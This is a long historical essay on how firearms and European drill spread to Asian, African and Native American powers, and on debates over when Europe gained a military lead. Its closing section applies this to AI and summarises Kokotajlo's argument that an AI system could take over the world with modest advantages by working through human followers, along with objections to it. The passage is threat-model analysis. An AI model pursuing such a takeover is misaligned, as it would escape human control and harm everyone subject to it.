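The war probably deterred sellers more than the threat of hanging did. New Netherland had threatened sellers with death for years without stopping them. The colonists of 1675 had seen Native forces destroy whole towns, and any powder they sold might soon be used against their own families. Their neighbours were watching for illegal sales for the same reason. The cooperation also had to last only about a year.

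### Where restrictions lasted longer

The Dutch ban worked for a time around Manhattan. Colonists and Indians there saw so much of each other that nobody could sell a gun secretly, according to the New Amsterdam History Center's *Journal of New Netherland 1647*. The local nations saw the Mohawks, who now had guns, collect tribute from peoples as far away as the coast. They resented the Dutch for refusing to sell them guns, called them cowards, and began to plot against them. Other grievances also helped cause the war that followed, but the refusal did not make the colony safer. By 1645 its enemies were getting their powder through other nations.

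Restrictions lasted much longer in the Spanish borderlands. Spain's colonies could legally trade only with Spain, through a small number of ports, and officials in New Mexico restricted arms sales to Native peoples. The Shoshone, or Snakes, could not make guns or powder, and between them and the British traders to the north stood the Blackfoot, who had an interest in keeping them unarmed. Silverman described the Blackfoot's considerable efforts to control the gun trade in their region in a lecture reported in American Hunter's *Gun Control in the 1750s*. The Shoshone were still poorly armed in the 1820s.

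The Snakes could not bargain as the Mohawks did, because they had no second supplier within easy reach. Similarly, the Tokugawa shoguns could limit gun production in Japan because they had only a few official gunmakers to supervise and no rival power was arming their subjects. The pope had none of these advantages against the Ottomans, who could make their own guns and powder and needed only some of the metal from abroad.

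Spain could not keep guns out of places where its rivals traded. Virginia and Carolina armed the Native nations north of Florida, and raiders from those nations destroyed most of Florida's Spanish missions.

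## Why muskets spread faster than drill and military finance

Bans seldom kept guns from people who wanted them, and most buyers armed themselves in large numbers within a few decades. They took much longer to copy Europe's drilled, salaried infantry. The table gives approximate dates for the four steps of adoption. It splits the last step, reorganisation, in two because many armies reorganised around guns without adopting European drill.

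| Case | First acquisition | Large numbers | Own manufacture | Reorganisation in their own way | European close-order drill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottomans | 1380s or 1390s | Cannon in the 1440s, most janissaries by about 1550 | 15th century | Wagon fort by 1448, volleys by 1605 | 1790s, lasting only after 1826 |
| Mughal India | By 1526, earlier elsewhere in India | 16th century | 16th century | Partial, from the 1570s | About 1750, in the states that followed the empire |
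| Japan | 1543 | By 1575 | Mid-1540s | By 1575 | Not before the 1840s |
| China | Own guns by the 1200s, Portuguese types in the 1520s | About 1400 | Portuguese types by 1524 | 1560, in Qi Jiguang's force | Not before the 1840s |
| Korea | Cannon in the 1300s, muskets in 1589 | 1594–96 | 1590s | 1593–96 | Not before the 1840s |
| Morocco | By 1541 | By 1578 | Partial | 1576–90 | Not before the 1840s |
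| West Africa | By 1602 on the Gold Coast | 1650s on the Gold Coast, after 1680 elsewhere | None | About 1680 to 1730 | None |
| Native North America (Mohawks) | 1630s | By 1643 | None | About 1640 | None |

Armies that changed in their own way, as Japan's and Korea's did, could reorganise quickly. But none of the powers in the table copied European drill on a large scale until about 1750, a century and a half after Willem Lodewijk's letter of 1594.

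The copying was faster than that gap suggests. By 1750 the firepower of French infantry had grown about tenfold, so drilled infantry was far more worth copying than in 1594. Indian rulers saw it in action when the British and French fought each other in India mid-century. Gordon, in *The limited adoption of European-style military forces by eighteenth century rulers*, finds that a few of them had raised similar regiments within about a decade. Most still had not by 1800.

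### What a regiment needs

A musket was cheaper to try out than drilled infantry. A hunter could buy one, try it and sell it if he didn't like it, but a ruler had to pay several hundred men for months before he knew whether they were any use. According to Gordon, a unit of fewer than 200 men could not fire fast enough to stop a cavalry charge, and a unit without cannon had to be larger still. The men also needed barracks during the monsoon and regular deliveries of grain and ammunition, because they could not live by foraging as cavalry did.

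Rulers who hesitated to adopt European methods had some evidence to support them. In 1772, cavalry of the Marathas, a confederacy of rulers in western and central India, attacked a British force as it struggled up the Western Ghats. The Marathas also defeated European-style troops by cutting off their supplies.

A treaty of 1802 gives an idea of the cost. The Peshwa, the nominal head of the Marathas, agreed to let the British East India Company station at least 6,000 infantry with artillery in his territory. To pay for them, he gave up districts that yielded 2.6 million rupees, according to *From 1802 to 1803*, a chapter of a nineteenth-century British history of the Marathas. If that was the yearly revenue, it comes to about 430 rupees for each infantryman, including the cost of guns and officers. In the 1780s, an informant at one Maratha court complained that a cavalryman there received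 barely 10 rupees a month, or 120 a year. The Company set its own price, so an Indian ruler could probably raise such infantry for less, but he still had to pay in cash.

### Land for horsemen

Cash was hard to find because Indian rulers had already promised much of their revenue to cavalrymen. A family that served with its horses could earn a *watan*, a hereditary right to a share of an area's taxes. In 1666 Rataji Mane, whose family served the sultan of Bijapur, helped repel an attack and received such rights in an area next to the family's existing lands. On the central plains of Malwa alone, more than eighty armed families held such positions.

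Cavalry service also offered a chance to rise in rank. Mahadji Sindia and Malhar Rao Holkar, two of the leading Maratha generals of the eighteenth century, both began as young troopers and commanded large contingents within ten years. An infantryman in a firing line had little chance to distinguish himself. A ruler who took back the cavalry's revenue to pay for infantry would therefore ruin his most powerful supporters and offer them nothing comparable.

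Many rulers looked for a compromise. Hyderabad and Oudh hired European-led units and kept them apart from the rest of the army, and Holkar developed only his artillery. The rulers of Nagpur at first ignored the new system. Gordon observes that the rulers who adopted it most eagerly owed the least to an old nobility. Mahadji Sindia was an illegitimate son, Tipu Sultan's father had seized power in Mysore, and Ranjit Singh led a movement based on the peasantry. They also ruled large states, so their revenue may explain the pattern as much as their weak ties to the nobility do.

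### Mysore

Tipu, who ruled Mysore in southern India from 1782 to 1799, went furthest. His army had uniforms, training manuals and an officer corps, and he created regimental colours and medals so that infantrymen could win honours too. In 1780, under his father, Mysore's army had destroyed a British column of several thousand men at Pollilur.

The Company defeated Mysore with the help of other Indian powers. In the war of 1790–92 it fought alongside the Marathas and Hyderabad, and Tipu had to give up about half his territory. Before attacking him again, the British set out to remove the French officers of Hyderabad's drilled troops, who might have helped him. Hilbert describes how the Nizam, Hyderabad's ruler, signed a treaty in September 1798 to dismiss these officers in return for money and some of Tipu's land. When they would not leave, he and the British used rumours and bribes to turn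 the troops against them, and British soldiers then had to rescue the Frenchmen. The next year, the British and their allies stormed Tipu's capital, Seringapatam, and he died in the fighting. His infantry had become good enough to worry his neighbours as well as the Company, and he had no strong ally left.

### Benoît de Boigne's battalions

Mahadji Sindia turned to European-style infantry after suffering setbacks against troops under a Scottish officer. In 1784 he hired Benoît de Boigne, a soldier from Savoy, to raise two battalions of 800 men with four guns each, according to *The European Military Adventurers in India* (2025). The force grew to about 8,000 men, who fought beside 20,000 traditional cavalry. De Boigne resigned in 1795 and returned to Europe with a fortune of £400,000, according to WEHD's *Benoit de Boigne*. By 1803 Mahadji's successor, Daulat Rao Sindia, and his ally the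 ruler of Nagpur had more than 30,000 regular infantry and gunners under European command.

The older cavalry suffered from this growth. The informant who complained about the troopers' pay added that they were selling their horses and still could not clear their debts, while Mahadji spent enormous sums on his new regiments. During the 1780s he replaced many of the troopers with men on cash salaries.

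In August 1803 the British went to war with Sindia and Nagpur. On 23 September Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, attacked their army at Assaye. FIBIS's *Battle of Assaye* gives these strengths:

| | British | Maratha |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry | 6,170 | 16,000 |
| Regular cavalry | 1,731 | Not listed separately |
| Other cavalry | 5,400 | 32,000 in all |
| Cannon | 22 | 245 |

The Maratha infantry probably included some less-trained men, because *From 1802 to 1803* puts Sindia's regular infantry in the region at only 10,000 to 12,000. Most of the horsemen were lightly armed raiders who avoided big battles, according to The Wire's *Assaye When British Blades Triumphed Over Maratha Guns*.

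Wellesley crossed the river Kailna beyond the end of the Maratha line, hoping to attack it from the side. The Maratha battalions turned to face him and formed a new line across his path, a difficult manoeuvre that required good drill. An officer quoted on the blog Isegoria counted 100 guns in less than a mile and described Company soldiers sheltering from them in dips in the ground. Another reported that men who had faced French artillery in Europe thought the Maratha gunners were just as good. Wellesley won, but he lost 1,638 men killed, wounded or missing, equivalent to a fifth of his regular troops.

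Pemble (1976), in *Resources and Techniques the Second Maratha War*, thinks that the Marathas' old methods would probably have led to a worse defeat. The paper rejects the argument of older histories that the new infantry itself caused the defeat and that Sindia should have kept to cavalry raids. RUSI's *The Anglo-Maratha Campaigns and the Contest for India*, a review of a book by Randolf Cooper, reports that superior Western technology did not decide the war. Some of the guns that burst on firing were European. Roy (2011), in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia*, notes that Sindia's artillery followed the French Gribeauval system of lighter, standardised field guns.

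### Officers who changed sides

The Company had tried to keep its methods secret. It forbade Indians, foreigners and even British Catholics to enter its artillery workshops. In 1765 it disbanded its Indian cavalry, partly because it feared the men would learn European massed charges. Indian rulers could still learn from the French or from European adventurers, but rulers who depended on these men as officers could lose them when war came.

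Sindia was short of officers even before the war. Pemble counts about 91 commissioned European officers in Maratha service, roughly one for every 330 regular soldiers. One brigade had filled 15 of its 26 officer posts, and another had only four officers. Most of the officers were British or the sons of British men and Indian women, so they had little wish to fight the Company. The governor-general offered to keep paying those who left Maratha service, and many accepted. Perron, de Boigne's French successor as commander, gave himself up within weeks.

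Most accounts say Anthony Pohlmann, a German officer, commanded the infantry at Assaye, but this is not certain. A deserter from Sindia's army heard that Pohlmann was absent and that his deputy, Dorson, had died leading the troops. Pemble distrusts this story because Dorson's name appears on a list compiled after 1811.

The British general Gerard Lake, who beat Sindia's northern army at Laswari that November, wrote that the result would have been very doubtful if its French officers had still been in command. Lake had just won a battle with heavy losses and had some reason to praise the losers. Still, the officers' desertion probably hurt Sindia more than any shortcoming in his weapons. Battalions that had lost most of their officers could hold a line and operate their guns, but nobody was left to coordinate them or change the plan.

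The Company could also replace lost men and guns more easily. *Empire and gunpowder* credits the Company with an efficient bureaucracy and standardised manufacture. Roy points out that it drew most of its soldiers and animals from India, so its advantage did not come only from Europe. It also ruled Bengal, and Indian bankers lent it money against future taxes and delivered cash to its armies in the field. Maratha rulers borrowed from such bankers too, but they had less secure revenue to offer.

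### The Sikh army after Ranjit Singh

Ranjit Singh inherited a following of about 5,000 men from his father, according to *The Rise and Growth of the Lahore Army Under Maharaja Ranjit Singh* (2024), and built a kingdom in the Punjab. He hired French, Italian and British officers to train his regular troops. After he died in 1839, most of the Europeans left, but Sikh Scholar reports that the army kept using their drill and artillery methods. By then the Sikhs had enough experienced officers and gunmakers of their own.

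They had more trouble with pay and command. The infantry earned more than the Company's soldiers, but World History Encyclopedia notes that their wages often arrived late. In the six years after Ranjit's death, rivals murdered several rulers and ministers, and each faction tried to buy the soldiers' support. The regular army grew from about 35,000 to 70,000 men. Soldiers elected committees that bargained with the government and sometimes overruled their officers. Meanwhile, the Company had stationed half its Bengal army, more than 39,000 troops, along the frontier, according to the Wallace Collection's *Ranjit Singh's Army His Firangis*.

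In December 1845 the Sikh army crossed the Sutlej River into British territory. According to the National Army Museum, members of the court who feared their own soldiers may have encouraged the crossing. At Ferozeshah, on 21 and 22 December, the British lost about 2,400 men and nearly ran out of ammunition. History Today's *Ferozeshah and the Sikh War, December 1845* quotes Governor-General Henry Hardinge as reportedly exclaiming, "One more such victory and we are undone." On the second day the Sikh commander Tej Singh arrived with fresh troops and faced the exhausted British, but withdrew.

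CLAWS, an Indian military think tank, attributes the war largely to British provocation and to the treachery of Tej Singh and a fellow general, Lal Singh. The National Army Museum treats the Sikh leaders' motives as disputed. Tej Singh may have misjudged how weak the British were, but both men were treated favourably after the war, which makes an honest mistake hard to believe. A determined attack that afternoon could well have destroyed Hardinge's army.

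Treachery explains less of the Sikh defeat in the second war, in 1848 and 1849. The peace terms had cut the Sikh army to 20,000 infantry and 12,000 cavalry and taken many of its guns. The Sikhs still inflicted more than 2,000 casualties on the British at Chillianwala in January 1849. Five weeks later, at Gujrat, the British brought up far more heavy artillery and bombarded the Sikh line for hours before their infantry advanced. The Company annexed the Punjab in March.

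Gordon doubts that European-style infantry helped a state survive. Hundreds of smaller Indian states that had kept their cavalry survived under British supervision because they posed little threat. Mysore and the Punjab could seriously threaten the East India Company, so it had more reason to destroy them.

### The Ottoman New Order, 1792 to 1807

Sultan Selim III first tried to reform the janissaries. *The Origins of Ottoman Military Reform* (Shaw, 1965) describes how he introduced new tactics and weapons in the artillery but gave up on the infantry. He then decided to create a separate army that would eventually replace the janissaries.

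The Nizam-i Cedid army grew out of European exercises staged as entertainment. In late 1791, during a war with Russia, the Ottoman grand vizier had a few renegades and prisoners perform them in front of his tent. Sultan Selim III saw the men drill after the peace of 1792, and their massed fire greatly impressed him. Shaw (1966), in *The Nizam-I Cedid Army under Sultan Selim III 1789-1807*, describes how the government recruited about a hundred men from the streets of Istanbul and trained them at an isolated estate ten miles north of the city. The site kept them away from the janissaries until they were strong enough to defend themselves.

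Selim's ministers argued over how to pay for the new troops. One group wanted to attach them to the old army so that the janissaries would be less alarmed. Another feared that the old corps would fight over any money taken from them. In 1793 Selim set up a separate treasury, which took over tax farms as they fell vacant and land grants whose holders had neglected their duties. It also collected taxes on wine, tobacco, coffee, wool and other goods. Its income rose from about 3 million piastres in 1795 to 6.5 million in 1798.

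The government announced the new army only in September 1794, when it had 468 men and 20 officers living in tents and wooden huts. The rules combined strict service with decent pay. Soldiers lived in barracks, trained constantly and served for at least three years. A man who left after that had to repay all his wages, but a wounded man could retire on full pay.

| Date | Men |
|---|---|
| September 1794 | 468 |
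| May 1797 | 2,536 |
| September 1799 | 4,317 |
| July 1801 | 9,263 |
| End of 1806 | 22,685 |

Shaw also writes that the army had almost 10,000 men at the end of Selim's reign. The smaller figure may leave out the provincial militia, since about half of the 22,685 men were stationed in Anatolia.

The growth caused problems. The training ground did not have enough room for everyone to drill, so from 1801 each company used it only every fourth day. Bored soldiers plundered villages along the Bosphorus, and deserters took their new muskets and became bandits. Still, some of the troops fought well. In 1799 about 700 of them helped hold off Napoleon in Palestine, and another 2,000 took part in the successful blockade of the French at Rosetta in Egypt.

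Selim had enough money for a small new army but not for replacing the old one. Pay and expenses at the original camp came to about a million piastres a year in the late 1790s, or roughly 400 for each man. At that rate, an army of about 100,000 men, the size of the old regiments, would have cost 40 million piastres a year, six times the new treasury's income. Selim would also have had to keep paying the janissaries until he dared to disband them.

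The janissaries refused to adopt the new training or serve beside the new troops, who therefore played only a small part in the main campaigns. In 1807 the auxiliaries who guarded the Bosphorus forts rebelled and marched into the city, joined by other soldiers and civilians. Selim quickly abolished the New Order army and let the rebels kill eleven statesmen, according to *Crisis and Rebellion in the Ottoman Empire*. Within days they had put his cousin Mustafa on the throne anyway. Mahmud II learned from this and destroyed the janissaries in 1826 before building an army on Selim's model. Some surviving New Order officers and men helped him train it.

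### Adoption-capacity theory

The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some states copy a new way of fighting and others do not. As the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power* summarises it, a state needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and its armed forces must be able to change how they recruit, train and operate. A state that cannot afford an innovation may look for an ally instead. Even rich states may fail to adopt an innovation that requires drastic reorganisation. Horowitz developed the theory with modern cases, including aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons.

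Muskets were cheap and required little reorganisation at first, so they spread almost everywhere. Small Indian states could not afford drilled infantry, and the Peshwa paid the East India Company to provide it. The Ottoman sultan Selim III had the money to start a drilled army but could not overcome the janissaries. Sindia, Ranjit Singh and the rulers of Mysore had large revenues and fewer established supporters to satisfy.

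The theory explains less about armies that had no need to change. Tokugawa Japan had no enemy to use new flintlocks or drill against, and African armies in Angola kept fighting in their own loose order because it worked better there. A lack of capacity isn't needed to explain either case.

Qi Jiguang drilled his troops in Ming China without European teachers, so drill did not simply spread from Europe to whoever could absorb it. A theory that treats the state as a single adopter also misses the difference between Qi's force and the rest of the Ming army.

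An army's ability to change is also hard to measure without looking at whether it changed. In his study of suicide bombing, Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age as a measure, assuming that older groups are more rigid. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better measure. The janissary corps was more than 400 years old and very large, so both measures correctly predict that it would resist change. Korea's Military Training Agency was new and small in 1593, so both predict that it would adapt easily. King Sŏnjo also had an advantage over Selim, because the Japanese invasion had already shattered the old army that might have stopped him.

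## When Asian powers fell behind Europe in war

The Indian rulers who raised drilled infantry in the eighteenth century were trying to catch up with Europe militarily. Tonio Andrade, a historian of China, uses the term "great military divergence" for the opening of a large gap in fighting power between European and Asian states. Historians have dated it as early as the sixteenth century and as late as the nineteenth.

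### Parker's early date

Geoffrey Parker puts the European lead earliest. His *Is The Military Revolution Dead Yet?* (2022) dates four changes in European land warfare: cannon that could smash walls in the 1430s, fortresses that could resist them in the 1520s, larger field armies in the 1540s, and volley fire supported by field guns in the 1590s. The Mershon Center's *Revising ‘The Military Revolution’*, which describes his plans for a new edition of *The Military Revolution*, also lists sailing ships that could cross oceans and fire heavy broadsides. Parker credits these changes with Europe's conquests on land and its control of the oceans by 1775.

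Parker accepts that many of Europe's military innovations had parallels elsewhere but thinks their scale in Europe was unique. He judges when warfare really changed by asking whether a commander from one period could have understood a battle in another. In his view, a general who fought at Lützen, in Saxony, in 1632 would have envied the firepower of 1914 but had little difficulty following the fighting. A Dutch admiral of 1639 would have understood Trafalgar in 1805 but not Jutland in 1916.

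This test is useful for dating new ideas in European warfare, but not for dating a European lead over Asia. Qi Jiguang was teaching volleys in China by 1560, and an Ottoman army rehearsed them in 1605. The test also misses steady improvements, such as the tenfold rise in the French infantry's rate of fire by 1750, which a general from Lützen would have understood. Parker's case is stronger for ships and forts, which Asian powers were much slower to match.

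### What gun prices can show

Hoffman tries to use prices to measure the steady improvement. If many small gunmakers compete and anyone can enter the trade, the price of a gun settles at what it costs to make. That cost depends on how much labor, material and capital a gun requires and on the price of each. If guns become cheaper while these inputs do not, gunmakers must be getting more out of them.

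Suppose a musket costs ten days of a craftsman's wages in 1600 and seven in 1700, and materials make up half the cost. If materials have become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages, that alone would lower the price to about nine and a half days. The rest of the fall comes from higher productivity, which must have grown by about 0.3 per cent a year. Hoffman's equation does the same calculation for several inputs at once:

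ln(p/w) = a − bt + s₁ ln(m₁/w) + s₂ ln(m₂/w) + …

Here p is the price of the gun, w is the skilled wage, t is the year, a is a constant, and b is the rate of productivity growth. Each m is the price of another input, and each s is that input's share of the cost.

The records rarely give all these prices for the same year, so Hoffman uses long-run averages and assumes plausible cost shares. As a check, he compares weapons with spades in England and lathing nails in France, civilian goods that craftsmen made in a similar way.

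| Weapon | Period | Growth a year, from input costs | Growth a year, against spades or nails |
|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | Not estimated | 0.3% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| English muskets | 1620–78 | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | Not estimated | 0.8% |

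Between 1463 and 1785, productivity in French cannon-making grew by 0.6 per cent a year, compared with 0.1 per cent or less in most of the pre-industrial economy. By the end of that period, French founders could make almost seven times as much cannon, by weight, from the same inputs. Part of this gain came from switching from bronze to cast iron, which cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram, although iron guns were heavier.

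Some of the estimates are weak. The English musket figure rests on seven prices, and neither French musket figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Powder may have become cheaper partly because ships brought saltpetre from India at lower cost. But Hoffman's method counts a flintlock as no better than a matchlock and leaves out drill and most naval warfare, so it probably understates Europe's progress.

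More importantly, Hoffman could not find a comparable series of prices for any Asian country, and the scattered prices available can't show when Europe took the lead. The Chinese figures are two estimates by Xu Guangqi, the official who wanted the Ming army to adopt Western weapons. Relative to food prices, Chinese muskets cost three to nine times as much as English and French ones. But the more expensive Chinese gun, from 1630, may have been a special model. The cheaper one, from 1619, cost 150 grams of silver, about twice the English price of 76 grams. The gap is wider relative to food because rice was cheap in China. An Indian gun of 1819 cost less silver than the cheap guns Britain had recently been exporting to Africa.

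Hoffman therefore also relies on the direction of trade in military skills. European gunfounders and officers sold their skills in Asia, but hardly any Asian experts sold theirs in Europe. By one estimate, there were 2,000 Portuguese renegades and mercenaries in India in 1565. Chinese craftsmen were arguably as good at casting cannon as anyone in Europe, but the Jesuits who helped the Ming and Qing contributed knowledge of how to design and test guns. They had learned it from books, and Europeans had gained it in their own wars. Hoffman concludes that the Ottomans, China and Japan had all fallen behind by the late seventeenth century, if not before.

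Hoffman compares European war to a tournament. Kings raised to seek glory spent heavily for a chance to win it, and those in the larger states had little to lose from defeat. After each war, the losers copied the winner. In Japan, the contest ended when the Tokugawa defeated their rivals. India had plenty of rivalry, but raising taxes for war was too difficult politically. EH.Net's review of Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, agrees that European rulers collected much more revenue per head and spent it on war, though it calls the comparative data for China and other states a bit sporadic.

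### Andrade and the long Qing peace

In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Andrade also argues that states improve their armies by fighting, but he puts the gap with China later. In his account, Europe moved ahead of China in guns between about 1450 and 1550, while the Ming faced few serious wars. The Chinese caught up from about 1550, and the two were roughly equal on land into the eighteenth century. Much of his evidence comes from battles, including Zheng Chenggong's victory over Dutch musketeers on Taiwan. He accepts that Europeans already had better warships and fortresses.

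In the late 1750s the Qing destroyed the Zunghars, their last great rival on the steppe. Andrade argues that the Qing army then fell out of practice. It still fought in Burma, Vietnam and Nepal and put down large rebellions at home, but no enemy threatened the dynasty's survival as the Manchus had threatened the Ming. This relative peace cannot be the whole explanation, because the Qing failed badly in Burma in the 1760s and still did not modernise. By 1809 they needed British and Portuguese help against pirates on their southern coast.

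In the same period, Europeans were turning gunnery into a science. In 1742 the English mathematician Benjamin Robins published a way to measure the speed of a musket ball. Robins fired it into a heavy wooden block that hung from a frame, and measured how far the block swung. The block takes up the ball's momentum, so

mv = (m + M)V

where m and v are the mass and speed of the ball, M is the mass of the block, and V is the speed at which they begin to swing together. If a 20-gram ball sets a 25-kilogram block moving at 36 centimetres a second, the ball was travelling at about 450 metres a second.

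Robins fired from different distances and found that the air slowed fast balls far more than earlier theorists had supposed. Extra powder therefore added less range than gunners expected. A light gun with a wide bore could fire a heavy ball with a small charge and still do great damage at close range. The Royal Navy adopted such a gun, the carronade, in 1779. European artillery schools taught their officers the new mathematics, while Chinese gunners had nothing similar.

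### Doubts about a lead on land

The political scientist Jason Sharman rejects the idea that better armies explain Europe's early expansion. In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman points out that European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. A few hundred men could not reproduce the huge drilled armies of the Thirty Years' War. Sharman attributes the expansion to local allies and, above all, to Europeans' deference to strong rulers. The Portuguese, for example, kept Macao by paying rent and obeying Chinese officials.

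Jacob (2022), in *What Military Revolution?*, makes a similar case and adds that local rulers used Europeans too. In sixteenth-century Florida, a king named Outina borrowed French soldiers to defeat a neighbour. The historian Jeremy Black, who edited *Global Military Transformations*, also doubts that Europeans had a general advantage on land before the nineteenth century. According to Parker, Black places the major changes in Western warfare either in the Middle Ages or after 1660.

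Sharman and Jacob are right that most early European conquests needed local help. The amount of land Europeans held, which Parker uses as evidence, is therefore a poor measure of how well their armies fought. European weapons and tactics may still have been better, since a small force may need allies even if each of its soldiers is as effective as several of the enemy's.

The historians disagree partly because they are measuring different things:

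| Historian | Main measure | When Europe was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Parker | New forts, ships and tactics, and the territory they helped to win | From the sixteenth century |
| Hoffman | Cost of making weapons, and who sold expertise to whom | By the late seventeenth century |
| Andrade | Quality of guns and results of battles against China | On land, from the eighteenth century |
| Sharman | Whether Europeans could conquer strong states by force | From the nineteenth century |

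Several of these dates can be right at once, because Europe was ahead in sending forces across an ocean long before it was ahead in land battles near the Chinese coast. In 1661, Dutch ships could reach Taiwan and no Chinese fleet could threaten Amsterdam, yet Zheng's men beat the Dutch in the field.

### The First Opium War, 1839 to 1842

By 1839 Britain was ahead of China on all these measures. That year the Qing commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated and destroyed more than 20,000 chests of opium from foreign merchants, most of them British, at Canton (Guangzhou). In the summer of 1840 a British fleet arrived with about 4,000 soldiers. The Qing had some 800,000 soldiers on their rolls, but they were scattered in small garrisons across the empire. Qing reinforcements often marched for weeks or months, while the British could attack almost anywhere on the coast.

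| | Qing forces | British forces | Age of the gap in 1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand weapons | Matchlocks, bows and spears | Flintlocks and a few percussion muskets | About 140 years for flintlocks, under 30 for percussion |
| Cannon | Mostly seventeenth-century designs with rough bores | Straight bores drilled from solid castings | About 70 years |
| Powder | Ground by hand, of uneven strength | Milled by machine from highly refined saltpetre | About 50 years for the best powder |
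| Gunnery | Experience and simple rules | Experience, training and measured ballistics | Up to 100 years |
| Sailing warships | Junks with few heavy guns | Ships with as many as 74 guns | About 200 years |
| Steamships | None | Armed paddle steamers | Under 20 years |

The dates are approximate, and some are for inventions that took decades to come into general use. Even so, they show that Britain's advantage came from both old and new gaps.

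Some of the fighting did not require new weapons or techniques. In July 1840 British sailing ships bombarded Dinghai, on the island of Zhoushan, and silenced most of the Chinese guns in nine minutes. A European fleet from a century earlier could probably have done much the same. Many of the Chinese cannon had mounts that crews could not easily turn or tilt, so a gunner often had to wait for a ship to cross his line of fire.

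British gunnery was less effective against thick stone. At Xiamen, the Qing had built a granite battery about a kilometre long. In August 1841, two of the largest British ships fired at it for hours and did little damage. British soldiers then landed near one end and captured it from the side and rear, which the builders had barely fortified. More than 300 years earlier, Italian engineers had designed bastions to prevent this kind of attack.

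Britain's advantage in muskets depended on the weather. During a storm near Canton in May 1841, several thousand villagers and militiamen with spears and farm tools surrounded a company of about sixty Indian soldiers in British service. Rain had soaked the company's flintlocks, so the men held off the crowd with bayonets. They were rescued by marines with percussion muskets, which could fire in the rain because they used a small metal cap of explosive instead of a flint and open pan. British chemists and gunmakers had been developing the idea since 1807, but the army was only beginning to issue these muskets when the First Opium War started.

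Steam gave the British their most important new advantage. The *Nemesis*, an iron paddle steamer that John Laird's shipyard near Liverpool finished around the start of 1840, could move without wind. It needed less than two metres of water, so it could enter creeks where large warships would run aground. In January 1841, near the forts below Canton, it fired a rocket that blew up a war junk. British engineers had developed these rockets from the iron-cased ones that Mysore's army used against the British in India.

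In 1842 steamers towed the British sailing warships up the Yangzi, in central China. The sailing ships might have made the journey alone with good winds, but the steamers made it faster and much less risky. In July the British attacked Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing. The Manchu garrison fought from street to street, and the British lost more men there than in any other battle of the war, but capturing the city allowed them to stop the grain. They went on to Nanjing, and the Qing accepted their terms in August.

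Chinese officials and craftsmen started copying the British during the war. Lin Zexu bought a British merchant ship for the Qing fleet. In Zhejiang, an official named Gong Zhenlin devised iron moulds for casting cannon more quickly. At Wusong in June 1842, the British captured several new boats with paddle wheels. The builders had copied the wheels of a steamer within two years, but they had no engines, so men inside the boats had to turn the wheels by hand.

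### How long the lead lasted

In earlier centuries Asian powers had usually needed only years or decades to catch up with a new European weapon. The Chinese were copying Portuguese swivel guns by 1524, and the Manchus made heavy cannon five years after they first faced them. Sharman also thinks Asian states generally closed such gaps quickly. European weapons were improving slowly by later standards, which made catching up easier.

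The same delay leaves a follower further behind when the leader is improving faster. At 0.6 per cent a year, Hoffman's rate for French artillery, a leader with a 20-year head start gets only about 13 per cent more cannon from the same inputs. At 3 per cent a year, the rate Hoffman finds for early handguns in Frankfurt between 1399 and 1431, the lead would be about 80 per cent.

The Qing military also barely improved during the roughly 80 years of peace that Andrade describes. French infantry's rate of successful fire grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1600 and 1750. At that rate, an army that stopped improving for 80 years would fall behind by a factor of more than three. This calculation leaves out steamships, which could do things that no number of junks could.

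Jacob observes that defeat gives armies a reason to reform, which victorious armies seldom do. The Qing lost to Britain in 1842 but let most of their wartime experiments lapse. They began seriously building arsenals and acquiring modern ships only in the 1860s, after another defeat, this time by Britain and France, and a vast civil war. By the 1880s they had German-built battleships, some of the best naval hardware in the world. They still lost most of their northern fleet to Japan in the war of 1894–95. Japan, like China, had been using matchlocks in the 1840s, but it had since rebuilt its government, taxes and officer training along with its weapons.

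## What the spread of firearms suggests about leads in AI

Chinese craftsmen copied the paddle wheels of British steamers within two years, but Britain won the First Opium War anyway. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers worry that a lead in AI could also be used before others can copy it. A few American companies build the most capable AI models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of data to do work that used to need a person. One of these companies, a government or an AI system acting on its own might pull well ahead of everyone else. Whether the others catch up in time depends on how long copying takes and how quickly the leader can act decisively.

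### Conquests that finished before the copying began

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a much larger society quickly. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage at a meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

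Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain this. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He thinks the conquerors also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar places. He concludes that an AI could take over the world without godlike technology. It might need only somewhat better software and judgement than its opponents, and it could work through human followers.

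Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, which helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. It also struck the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, before the final siege. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Afonso, and that even a society that had lost nine-tenths of its strength would still have been far stronger than Pizarro's small band. This assumes that power falls in proportion to population. An empire that loses its ruler, his heir and most of its officials may lose the ability to act together, which would weaken it more than a smaller population would. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat about times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories, but he did not explain what in them had changed his mind.

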